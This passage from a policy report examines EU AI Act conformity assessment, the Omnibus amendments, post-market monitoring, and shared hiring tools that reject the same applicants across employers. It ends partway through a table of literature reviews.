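Annex VII largely resembles Module H1, but few of the product laws in the table offer H1. Many let manufacturers choose Module B with C, B with F, or G, none of which includes an audit of the quality management system.

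That is usually enough for a gas boiler without AI. Every boiler that leaves the factory should behave like the one the inspector examined, and F lets her check that it does. If software that learns from data controls the flame, the manufacturer may later release a new version, and the boiler may react to conditions nobody tested in the laboratory. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a one-time examination of a black-box or continuously learning system is inconclusive. The assessor also needs to know how the manufacturer tests updates and responds to faults, and has to return later to check whether it follows its procedures.

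The article's argument is strongest for systems that change after they are sold. A frozen model is easier to test once, although it can still perform worse when the conditions in which it is used change. The article identifies a gap in the rules but doesn't show that the gap has caused harm, and it could hardly do so because the duties do not apply yet.

#### What the Omnibus repaired

Jacobs and colleagues published on 17 July 2026, a week before the final text of the Omnibus appeared, so they could comment only on the Commission's proposal. The proposal would have required an audit of the quality management system for all AI in Section A products, but it would also have deleted the sentence that required assessors to examine the AI system's technical documentation and, if necessary, test the system. The researchers warned that this would replace the old weakness with its opposite. Under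 Module H, a manufacturer could then have passed without any outside body testing the AI itself.

The European Union avoided this in the adopted text. The new Article 43(3) requires assessment of the quality management system, including the later surveillance audits, and keeps the powers to examine data, run tests and inspect models. On paper, this closes the gap for Section A products that go to a notified body.

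The gap in outside auditing remains for machinery, which the Omnibus moved to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements, including some on quality management, to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. But Article 43(3) no longer covers machinery, and according to the cross table, even machines in the highest-risk group can be assessed under modules B and C together, or module G. A manufacturer may therefore have to maintain a quality management system for its AI that no outsider ever audits, unless the EU also changes the assessment procedures.

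The amended article is also unclear about manufacturers that can opt out of using a notified body because they have applied harmonised standards. They keep that option if their standards also cover all the AI Act's requirements. But the same paragraph applies the rules on audits and surveillance, which are written for assessments that involve a notified body. Most likely, these manufacturers assess their own quality management systems, but the Commission should confirm this in its guidelines.

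#### Products that never become high-risk

A product's AI counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment. Legislators usually require one for dangerous products, but they made most of these rules before anyone expected AI in the products. Jacobs and colleagues object that AI can make a harmless product dangerous, and that the classification doesn't take this into account. If a manufacturer gives a safety function to a model that sometimes fails unpredictably, the product may still not require an outside assessment. The AI is then not high-risk, so the risk management duties and data requirements don't apply to it.

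As a partial remedy, the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour", which brings them into the high-risk class. Most other product laws have no such rule.

Jacobs and colleagues worry most about custom-made medical devices. Apart from implants in the highest risk class, these devices need no outside assessment, even where a mass-produced equivalent would, so none of the high-risk duties apply to AI in them. The researchers call this a legislative failure that needs urgent correction. The rule is inconsistent, but it may affect few AI systems, because a custom-made device is one that a manufacturer makes to a written prescription for a single patient. Software that a company sells to many hospitals and adjusts to each patient would normally not qualify.

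A toymaker that applies harmonised standards covering all the safety requirements uses Module A, which involves no outside body. Read literally, Article 6(1) would then exclude the toy's AI from the high-risk class. Jacobs and colleagues argue for ignoring the standards when classifying a product, because another part of the Act would otherwise have no purpose. The Omnibus supports their reading by providing that high-risk status does not remove a manufacturer's option to rely on standards. That provision would make little sense if relying on standards ended the high-risk status.

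The Omnibus narrowed the class in other respects. It tightened the definition of a safety component and excluded products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. It added no general rule for products that AI makes more dangerous.

#### What assessors must prove

The choice of procedure also affects what an assessment body must know. These bodies usually prove their competence through accreditation against an international standard, and the network of European accreditation bodies recommends one for each procedure. For Annex VII and most of the sector procedures, it recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, which is for bodies that certify products and covers both technical and organisational checks. For Module H, it often recommends EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, which is for auditors of management systems, with an extra requirement to know the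 product.

Three of the procedures rely on a standard for inspection bodies that doesn't require competence in quality management. Jacobs and colleagues found that this causes no problem, because two of these procedures involve no compulsory outside check and the third works only in combination with Module H1. They judge the competence rules largely adequate, but view the procedures themselves less favourably.

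These standards concern assessment in general, so a body could satisfy them and still have nobody who can recognise biased training data. The new annex of codes should help, because a body has to specify the codes for which it wants designation. The annex has 11 codes for types of product, three for biometrics and eight for AI technologies, such as generative AI and systems that process text, images or sound. A more specific standard, ISO/IEC 42006, already exists for bodies that certify AI management systems. DAkkS reports that another, ISO/IEC 42007, on conformity assessment for AI, should appear in late 2027.

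### How many notified bodies are there?

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that no state had formally designated a notified body under the AI Act as of early 2026. That may have changed since, but no later official count is available.

Some companies are preparing, including DEKRA, a large German testing company, which advertises that it is accredited as a certification body for all three categories of biometric AI. Accreditation shows that a body is competent, but a national authority still has to designate it and notify the Commission and the other member states before it can issue certificates under the Act. According to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*, some member states are late in appointing these authorities, which could delay AI-enabled medical devices.

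The Omnibus temporarily allows notified bodies that already work under a sector's product law to assess that sector's high-risk AI too, if an authority has checked their independence and competence in AI. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The regulation's preamble describes this power as lasting 18 months, so it would end six months before the duties for product AI begin. This helps manufacturers who want an early assessment, but the bodies will need full designation by the time certificates become compulsory.

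Biometric providers have no such interim arrangement. If the standards are not ready and no conformity assessment body has been designated by 2 December 2027, a company with a new high-risk biometric system will have no lawful way to sell it in the EU.

### Published procedures, and who has tried them

Annex VI lists what a provider must verify but gives no method for doing so. In 2022, Luciano Floridi and other researchers at Oxford published capAI, an early attempt to supply one. It has three parts. An internal review protocol covers design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement, with questions and evidence for each stage. A summary datasheet contains the information for the EU database. An optional external scorecard describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance for customers and the public.

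The capAI protocol's questions would suit a small vendor that has never done a conformity assessment. But Floridi and colleagues wrote the protocol for the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, so users have to compare each step with the final Act. No published study appears to show that teams using capAI find more faults than teams without it, or that two teams using it would reach the same result for the same system.

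Later guides have similar limits. iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a summary from a standards retailer, describes a European technical report that explains the available modules and assessment activities and the standards that apply to each. A vendor using the report would still need a test plan.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) goes further and assesses an AI system that recognises emotions from faces, using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The researchers stress that this is not a conformity assessment under the AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and using it does not lead to an EU declaration of conformity.

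The trial used an emotion recognition system, and the provider of such a system could easily take the wrong assessment route. Emotion recognition belongs to the biometric group, so until the standards are finished, the provider would need a notified body and could not self-certify. The trial shows that a team can work through a structured catalogue on a real system. But it is a single example, like the Scania case that Buscemi and colleagues described, so it can't show how many faults the method misses. Measuring that would require giving several teams a system with known faults and counting how many each team found.

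### Should vendors assess themselves?

The simplest objection to internal control is the conflict of interest. The CV tool's vendor earns nothing from it until it signs the declaration. The vendor also chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets unclear results, and its developers may have promised a delivery date. This can bias even an honest assessment, because people who have worked on a product for two years tend to believe in it.

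Another objection is that a provider can add documents to a process it controls without adding any independent verification. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) distinguishes how auditable a provider makes itself from how well others can check it independently. The vendor's file could grow from 100 pages to 400 while every figure in it still came from the vendor's own test set.

*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) compares internal control to an internal audit. The risk of collusion is higher than with an outside auditor, but people inside the company have access to the system and can still influence its design. The Commission made a similar argument for internal control in its 2021 proposal, saying that providers were best placed to intervene early, the sector was changing quickly and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning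 to develop.

This is a good argument for an internal assessment, but not for omitting an external one. A notified body under Annex VII also sees more than most outside auditors, because it can demand data and tests.

Cost and scarcity are better reasons not to require outside assessment. The expense is hardest on small vendors, and a requirement that nobody can fulfil would keep useful tools off the market. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines of its new medical device law, partly because notified bodies could not process all the applications in time. No notified body had been designated for AI as of early 2026, so sending every hiring, credit and education system to one would probably cause a longer queue. Outside assessors are also not fully independent, since providers choose and pay them, much as New York's employers do with their auditors.

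Defenders of internal control also argue that the risk of a fine, a ban and a lawsuit deters vendors from signing false declarations. For breaches of a provider's duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for small companies the lower of the two applies. If the CV tool's vendor has a turnover of €5 million, the maximum is €150,000. If authorities catch one such vendor in twenty, the expected fine is at most €7,500, compared with the €300,000 it would cost to collect more data on small groups in the earlier example.

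Authorities can also order a provider to withdraw its system. If the tool is the vendor's only product and a withdrawal costs it a year's turnover, the same one-in-twenty chance amounts to an expected loss of €250,000. Fines alone would be a weak threat, but the threat of withdrawal can work if authorities investigate often enough and are willing to remove products.

Liability protects job applicants less than it protects patients. Jacobs and colleagues remind manufacturers that a CE marking is no defence against product liability, and a patient injured by a faulty device can sue under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. That directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or lost earnings alone. A nurse who misses out on an interview would have to rely on equality law, usually in a claim against the hospital. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*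 notes that the proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove through disclosure of evidence and rebuttable presumptions, but the Commission withdrew it.

On balance, internal control is defensible as a temporary solution. It is weakest for tests of how a system treats different groups, because the people who lose out seldom know it and so seldom complain or sue. Two cheaper improvements would be to have an outsider repeat only these tests, on data the vendor has not seen, and to publish the results in the EU database.

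Article 43(6) of the Act also allows the Commission to extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to the other Annex III uses. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity will be easy to assess. To assess internal control, the Commission would have to collect a sample of vendors' files, since these are not public, and repeat some of their tests.

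### After the sale

An assessment done before the sale can't show how recruiters will use the tool or how applicants will react to it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) says the Act addresses this by combining the initial conformity assessment with monitoring after the sale and a test of whether later changes amount to a "substantial modification".

#### Monitoring

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to check whether the systems still comply. Mökander and colleagues see this monitoring as an audit of a system's effects, and the conformity assessment as mainly an audit of its purpose and construction.

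The provider writes a monitoring plan before the sale and includes it in the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for the CV tool. A useful plan for the tool would specify which figures the vendor collects, from whom and how often, and what change in them triggers an investigation.

The vendor can detect some changes much sooner than a single hospital can. Suppose the tool places 44% of the hospital's foreign-trained nurse applicants in the top half of the list, and an update lowers this to 34%. A standard statistical test needs about 190 such applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The hospital gets about 180 a year, so it would need slightly more than a year. A vendor that receives data from twelve similar hospitals would need about a month.

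But the vendor depends on its customers for these data. Although the scores may be on the vendor's servers, only the hospital knows whom it interviewed and hired, and data protection law limits what it may pass on. The contract should therefore specify which figures the hospital will report, preferably as totals by group.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. They must do so immediately once they establish that the system caused the incident or probably did, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer becomes aware of it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the CV tool should count. A vendor rarely learns of such a breach unless it looks for one. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* argues that a duty to report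 does little by itself. Its effect depends on how many incidents are detected, whether anyone can trace them to the system, how fast reports arrive, and what regulators can do about them.

#### Which changes require a new assessment?

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if it stays with the same customer. A change made after the sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

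| Change to the CV tool | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The vendor corrects a fault in how the list appears on screen | No |
| It retrains the model every quarter, within limits set out in the original file | No |
| It starts to sell the tool for choosing which employees to dismiss | Yes, because the purpose is new |
| It adds scores for writing style, and the gap between groups grows beyond its own threshold | Yes, if the file did not provide for this |
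| It replaces the language model that reads the CVs | Depends on the effect, which the vendor has to test |

The preamble of the AI Act treats a "substantial modification" as equivalent in substance to the "significant change" that ends the exemption for systems already on the market. A vendor that calls a change minor can therefore avoid a new assessment and, for an exempt system, all the high-risk duties.

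The exception for planned changes is useful because vendors don't want to repeat the procedure every quarter, but it also gives them a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. "We may retrain the model to improve performance" would cover almost any change. A better description would specify the type of data, the tests after each retraining and the results that would lead the vendor to stop the release.

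#### Models that someone else updates

The last row of the table will matter for many products. Suppose the CV tool sends each CV to a general-purpose model that another company runs. The vendor completes its assessment in January. In March the supplier changes the model, and in June it switches the old version off. The vendor has changed nothing itself, but the tool now differs somewhat from the one it assessed.

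The vendor remains responsible for the tool as its provider. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes the provider as inheriting a duty to include the model's limitations in its own system's risk assessment. Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose models to provide the information needed for this. Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on information, technical access and other assistance. The EU's Omnibus strengthened this rule by expressly naming AI models and making breaches punishable with fines. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

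Neither article expressly entitles the vendor to keep an old version or to get a set period of notice before a change. A small vendor may have to accept the standard terms of a supplier with millions of customers, but it should at least look for a supplier that offers fixed versions and announces when it will withdraw them.

The vendor can run the old and new versions on the same test CVs before it switches. Suppose the old version puts 42 of 200 strong foreign-trained nurses in the bottom half and the new one puts 54 there. If each version were tested on a separate sample, chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.16). Using the same 200 CVs lets the vendor see that 18 nurses moved into the bottom half and only six moved out, a split so uneven that chance would produce one like it about 2% of the time. The test requires no access to the supplier's model, but the old version must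 still be running, so the vendor has to do it before June.

If the supplier changes the model without notice, the vendor can only discover the change by repeating the test regularly and comparing the results with the stored ones. The vendor then has to decide whether the change is a substantial modification. The definition of that term doesn't require the provider to have made the change itself, so a change that pushes the tool beyond its documented limits probably calls for a new assessment. The vendor would also need a way to stop the tool at short notice, since the version it assessed may no longer be available.

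Supervision also depends on who built the model. The AI Office in Brussels supervises a hiring tool if the company selling it also built the general-purpose model behind it. If an independent vendor builds the same tool on that company's model, a national authority supervises the vendor. One faulty model update could therefore lead to cases before the AI Office and several national authorities at once, and they would have to share information to notice the common cause.

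## How are effects on society as a whole assessed?

A faulty update to one general-purpose model can reach dozens of hiring tools in the same week. Each vendor may see only a small change in its own product, while a nurse who applies to ten employers encounters the same fault ten times. Risk management, rights impact assessments, audits and conformity assessments would probably all miss this combined effect, because each examines one system or one organisation's use of it.

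### Harm to a person, a group and a society

A foreign-trained nurse who misses out on an interview suffers individual harm. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) uses the term "collective harm" for the sum of such losses among people who share a characteristic. Societal harm affects an interest everyone shares, including people who never apply for a job. Smuha's examples are equal treatment, democracy and the rule of law. Harm can also extend to a market, for instance if every hospital in a region screens out the same nurses and leaves posts empty.

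The law mostly relies on people to challenge harm to themselves, and Smuha argues that this works badly for societal harm. People often don't know that a system has affected them, or their loss is too small to justify a lawsuit, or they have consented to the practice. The wider effect may take years to appear, and it builds up from many uses that are each almost harmless. It is also hard to hold anyone responsible, because component suppliers, the organisations that use the system and their staff all contribute to the harm.

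### What the AI Act covers

According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the Act is meant to provide a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU Charter, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". Article 9, which sets out the risks providers must look for, mentions only health, safety and fundamental rights. The preamble's explanation of risk management lists the same three, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 65* page shows.

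If democracy and the environment count as fundamental rights, Article 9 covers them. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) seems to read the Act this way, since its *Objectives, target group and application timeline* refers to "fundamental rights such as democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". The word "including" in Article 1 supports this reading. But Article 9(3) leaves out risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce. The vendor of the CV-screening tool can train it to recognise foreign degrees, but no design change would remove the risk that comes from forty hospitals having bought the same product.

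An assessor who works for the vendor should therefore try to express a societal concern as a risk to a particular right, and then ask how changing the tool could reduce that risk. For example, low scores for trade union work endanger freedom of association, and the vendor can correct them. Any concern that can't be addressed this way probably falls outside Article 9. It may also fall outside the hospital's fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers only the hospital's own use.

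The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", but the term applies only to the most capable general-purpose models. Their suppliers must assess and reduce such risks, while the vendor of a hiring tool has no equivalent duty. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), concludes more generally that the cumulative effects of AI on society largely fall outside the EU's legal categories. Many of these effects come from lawful design choices, such as how a system ranks items, and no single incident brings them to a regulator's attention.

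### Ten employers, one tool

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants, and every applicant applies to all ten. If the employers' errors are independent, all ten reject about 6 in a million qualified applicants (0.3¹⁰). If they all use the same tool and it wrongly rejects the same people each time, all ten reject 30% of qualified applicants.

| | Errors independent | Half the errors shared | All errors shared |
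|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants whom each employer wrongly rejects | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong rejections per person, on average | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qualified applicants whom all ten reject | 0.0006% | 15% | 30% |

In the middle column, every employer's tool misreads the same 15% of CVs and makes its other errors independently. Sharing half of the errors produces half of the maximum effect, so the effect does not require identical tools.

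An employer can measure only the first row. Its error rate is 30% in every column, and its impact ratios could also be the same. Ten careful and honest assessments would therefore look the same whether six people in a million were shut out or 300,000. Only someone who can follow the same applicants across employers can tell these cases apart.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) introduced the idea of monoculture to research on hiring. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. In the paper's model, firms take turns to hire their favourite remaining candidate, and each uses either its own ranking or one that a single vendor supplies to every buyer. As *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises the result, firms that share an algorithm may hire weaker applicants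 than firms with independent methods, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each of those methods. When errors are independent, one firm can hire a good candidate whom another has overlooked.

That result was about the quality of hiring. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) examined the effect on applicants. They proposed that outcome homogenisation, in which the same people fail everywhere, increases when systems share components. Two competing products could therefore reject the same nurses if both were built on the same language model.

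### What researchers have measured

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor whose algorithms score job applicants on how they play online games. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications and 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, the algorithms did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The paper treats these as rejections because employers seldom looked at those applicants again.

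About 10% of the people who applied to four positions got no recommendation. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all of them, which is also more than chance would produce. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But applicants who chose among the kinds of jobs that similar people apply for would need 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

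For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejections were about as common as independent decisions would predict. This gives only limited support to the idea that the excess at pymetrics comes from the shared vendor, because the economists had designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, so there was little reason for the same ones to fail everywhere. Real applicants differ in ability, and some of those whom pymetrics rejected ten times may have been poor candidates. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. Most people in the pymetrics data applied only once, so total rejection across several employers could affect only a minority of them.

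Language models show a similar pattern in simulations. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten open models from different companies a vacancy and two invented candidates, and asked which to invite. They varied one candidate's apparent race, sex and age, and made 121,600 requests to each version of each model. All ten base versions, which had only learned to predict text, rejected the same candidate in 5.6% of cases. After the models were trained further to follow instructions, the share rose to 17.3%, ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

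Part of this agreement is desirable, because the further training also made the models better at matching skills to vacancies. But the training made eight of the ten models less likely to choose older applicants, and Bone and colleagues attribute most of the inequality between groups to age. All ten were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the figures may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

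*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that people were somewhat more likely to be rejected by every firm in a simulation when the firms all used one company's models, or all used the newest ones, than when they chose models at random. Hospitals could therefore make the problem worse collectively by each buying the latest model, even if that is a sensible choice for each hospital.

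### Does a shared tool leave more people without work?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture, where many employers use the same tool, is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan had helped to start the debate in 2021. If 1,000 nurses compete for 700 posts, 300 end up without one whatever tools the employers use. With a shared tool, a nurse ranked second by one hospital may get the post at the next, because the nurse ranked first has already taken a job.

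The smallest case has two firms with one post each and three candidates. If the firms share a ranking, any given candidate comes last, and so gets no job, in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, any given candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings. The chance of getting no job is one in three either way. On this view, the ten-employer example exaggerates the harm because it assumes that employers with different tools would hire more people in total.

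Hedden and Raghavan show that whether sharing one tool could exclude a whole group depends on how biased the available tools are. If every tool ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is excluded. If no tool is that biased, sharing one rules this out, whereas using different tools could still exclude a group through an unlucky combination. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm determines the outcome. In the pymetrics study, for example, a single vendor held the results of 156 employers.

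They are more concerned about the information lost when everyone uses the same tool. Using different tools combines several judgements of the same person and makes it more likely that someone will try an unusual candidate. A vendor could recover much of what is lost by combining many different algorithms into one, though it is unclear whether that is practical.

The argument about numbers is correct where employers fill every post. It is less convincing for nursing, where there are often more posts than suitable applicants. A hospital that screens out the nurses it needs may leave the post empty, and then a shared error does reduce the number of people in work. Hedden and Raghavan mention a similar possibility, that searches can fail because firms all pursue the same candidates. A count of rejections is therefore not enough for an assessor. Unfilled posts and the length of job searches would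 show much more clearly whether a shared tool harms the labour market.

### Methods that look beyond one system

There are many lists of societal risks. One taxonomy that Irigoyen and colleagues reproduce has 13 categories, including democracy, the economy, the environment and power. It is much harder to find out whether a given system contributes to any of these risks, and some of the available methods have produced far more results than others.

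#### Assessment modelled on planning law

Smuha proposes borrowing from environmental law, which requires an impact assessment before a project such as a motorway goes ahead. A public body that wanted an AI system would first assess its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It would publish the result and let anyone comment, whether or not the system could harm them personally. It would then have to justify its decision, evaluate the system regularly and open it to independent audits.

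Environmental assessments also have to consider how a project's effects add up with those of other projects, and an assessment of a hiring tool should do the same. The hospital would have to find out how many other employers of nurses in the region use the same tool or the same underlying model. This would be very hard at present, because the EU database records use by public authorities but not by private employers.

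Smuha wrote in 2021, in response to the Commission's proposal, and the final Act contains no general duty to consult the public. Impact assessment has achieved more for the data centres that house AI. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, reports that an environmental court in Chile required the assessment of a data centre in Cerrillos, part of Santiago, to cover its effects on the climate. The court reviewed the content of that assessment, whereas no authority has to approve a fundamental rights impact assessment.

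#### Participation

People outside the organisation can point to effects that its staff would not think of. HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method, includes them in assessing effects on democracy and the rule of law. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) warns that evaluations without such people may reflect the researchers' assumptions rather than people's experience.

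Participation works less well for effects that people cannot recognize from their own experience. A nurse with ten rejections cannot tell whether the employers assessed her independently or all used the same program. A nurses' association that collected its members' rejections, with dates and employers, might notice a pattern and could then ask the hospitals which tools they use.

#### Studies of whole populations

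The pymetrics study, which belongs to this group, is the strongest evidence available on shared hiring tools because it follows real people across real employers. Such data are rare. The company provided its data voluntarily, under an agreement that protected its confidential information but gave it no veto over the research. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their results may discourage other vendors from sharing data.

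The study also shows that pooling data can hide adverse impact. Across all positions together, no racial group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. But 10.6% of individual positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. An authority with data from many employers would therefore have to examine each position as well as the whole market.

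#### Incident databases

Databases of AI incidents can show that the same fault has appeared in several places. But they miss harms that nobody notices, and they miss even more of the effects on society, because a slow loss of trust in public decisions, for example, can't be tied to a specific date or a single victim.

#### Environmental accounting

This is the easiest societal effect to calculate, at least in principle:

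emissions = cases × energy per case × overhead of the data centre × carbon intensity of the electricity

Suppose the CV tool uses 3 watt-hours per application, cooling and other overheads add 20%, and each kilowatt-hour causes 0.25 kg of CO₂. Processing the hospital's 2,000 applications a year then uses 7.2 kilowatt-hours and causes 1.8 kg of CO₂, about as much as driving a car 12 km. These figures are invented and leave out training the model, but no plausible change would make the hospital's share of emissions important.

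The problem arises where the computing for millions of such uses is concentrated. Marciniak describes how Ireland's energy regulator adopted a new policy for connecting data centres to the grid, and how competition for electricity in parts of London has contributed to housing delays. More efficient models may not solve this, because people run more tasks when each one is cheaper.

Outsiders often lack the inputs for the formula. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that some computing companies will not reveal a data centre's postcode, which is needed to look up the carbon intensity of its electricity. The AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption, but the vendor's technical file has to describe only the computing resources used to develop, train and test its tool.

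#### Outside audits with a right to data

*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million EU users to give data to researchers vetted by an authority. The AI Act gives researchers and civil society no such right, even for high-risk systems. Scientists who study these systems depend on voluntary cooperation and sometimes get only documents, as with the algorithm of Austria's employment service.

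Hartmann and colleagues want to extend access under both laws and include journalists and non-governmental organisations. They also mention the concern that large companies may use their market power to influence auditors. A legal right to data would reduce this danger, because researchers could not lose access for publishing an unwelcome result. It would also have made the pymetrics study possible without the company's goodwill. However, access to one vendor's data would not reveal whether its competitors reject the same people.

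### How often does anyone evaluate these effects?

In the largest count so far, Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers had published with new general-purpose models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They scored how thoroughly each source covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data workers and content moderators. A score of 0 means the source reported nothing on the subject, and 3 means it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation.

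Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside studies 2.64. The gap is real but probably exaggerated, because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these seven subjects. That search excluded any outside study that evaluated none of them, while a developer's report counted even if it covered none.

The trend over time is more informative, because it compares developers with developers. On environmental costs, the quarterly figures average about 1.7 for the 17 models released in 2022 and 0.2 for the 47 released in the first nine months of 2025. Developers evidently know how to report energy use, since some used to do it. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data workers and moderators. In ten interviews, developers gave commercial and political reasons for such gaps. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product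 adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Even this count does not cover societal effects in the sense used here. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out inequality, trust, concentration of power and effects on the labour market, because these depend on how people use a model. Their figures are also for general-purpose models, so they do not apply directly to hiring or credit tools. For high-risk systems, the closest figure comes from Buscemi and colleagues, who list three methods out of 66 for societal and environmental well-being.

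*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on an online forum, scored 21 governance instruments against 29 types of risk and found that they left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. The scores are one person's judgement, and the existence of a rule would not show that anyone had carried out an evaluation.

### Who should do the work?

The case for having the provider assess these effects is that it knows the system and can change it. Reuel and colleagues point out that only developers can report reliably on where their data came from, who labelled it and what computing they used. The vendor of the CV tool also knows more about shared errors than any hospital. If it holds the scores from forty customers, it can check how many people its tool ranks low at all of them, provided data protection law allows it to link the scores.

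But the vendor cannot see its competitors' results, even if their tools rely on the same language model. It would also have to report that its own commercial success was part of the problem. The interviews with developers suggest it might understate this, since one developer admitted to playing down bias in the current political climate.

Only public authorities could compel many vendors and employers to provide data. Smuha proposes a public monitoring body, like the European Environment Agency, that would publish independent information on AI's effects. She concedes that the rule of law is harder to measure than air pollution, but existing indices break it down into measurable parts. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that US agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, because the workforce statistics that employers submit cannot be used to follow an applicant from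 one company to another. Market shares would be a poor substitute for these records, since different companies' models can reject the same people. Kommerskollegium considers new legislation unnecessary and asks for better access to data, better tools for risk assessment and stronger supervision under existing laws.

The objections to this are practical. Several member states have been slow to set up the authorities that the AI Act already requires, and a register that links people's job applications would itself be a privacy risk. An authority also learns of a problem later than the vendor could.

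The authority has to calculate how often the same applicants are rejected by every employer, because nobody else can. Providers should supply the data and correct the faults the authority finds. A sample of applicants would be enough, without a permanent register. It would contain each applicant's coded identity, the outcome of each application, and the tool and model behind that outcome. Suppose 600 nurses applied to the same four hospitals, which rejected 40%, 50%, 60% and 50% of them. If the decisions were independent, all four would reject 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 6%, which is 36 nurses. If the records show 90, something links the decisions. The link may be a shared model, or some of the 90 may not have been qualified for any of the posts. To find out, the authority could have experienced recruiters read the 90 applications without seeing the scores.

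## What evidence shows that these assessments work?

Even an authority that found the same nurses rejected by every hospital would not know whether better assessments could have prevented it. Four questions help to judge an assessment method, put here in terms of the CV-screening tool:

- **Coverage:** does the method lead assessors to the harms that matter, such as low scores for foreign-trained nurses?
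- **Agreement:** would two competent assessors reach the same result for the same tool?
- **Prediction:** do tools with worse ratings go on to do more harm?
- **Effect:** do applicants suffer less harm if the law requires the assessment?

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, two assessors whose checklist has no entry for foreign degrees may agree perfectly and both miss the problem. Agreement is also the easiest to study, since it requires only two assessors and one system, whereas measuring an effect means following real applicants for years.

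### What the literature reviews looked for

Reviewers describe a young field, though their descriptions are overall impressions rather than counts. Irigoyen and colleagues found many methods theoretical or tied to one field. *Why it Remains Challenging to Assess Artificial Intelligence* (Brecker, Lins and Sunyaev, 2023) describes AI assessments as "mainly at a prototypical stage". A later discussion paper, *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Sunyaev, Benlian and colleagues, 2025), adds that research on adapting established risk management to AI "remains limited".

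Other reviews have narrower subjects. *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks’ Suitability (for Low-Capacity Actors)* (Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy, 2025) covers small firms and public bodies. Folberth, Jahnel and colleagues collected proposals for regulating AI in *Tackling problems, harvesting benefits* (2022). In 2023, Xia and colleagues mapped frameworks for assessing AI risk, and Stahl and colleagues reviewed AI impact assessments.

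| Review | Sample | What the reviewers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Irigoyen and colleagues | Not stated; 12 works cited on risk analysis | The main idea of each method |
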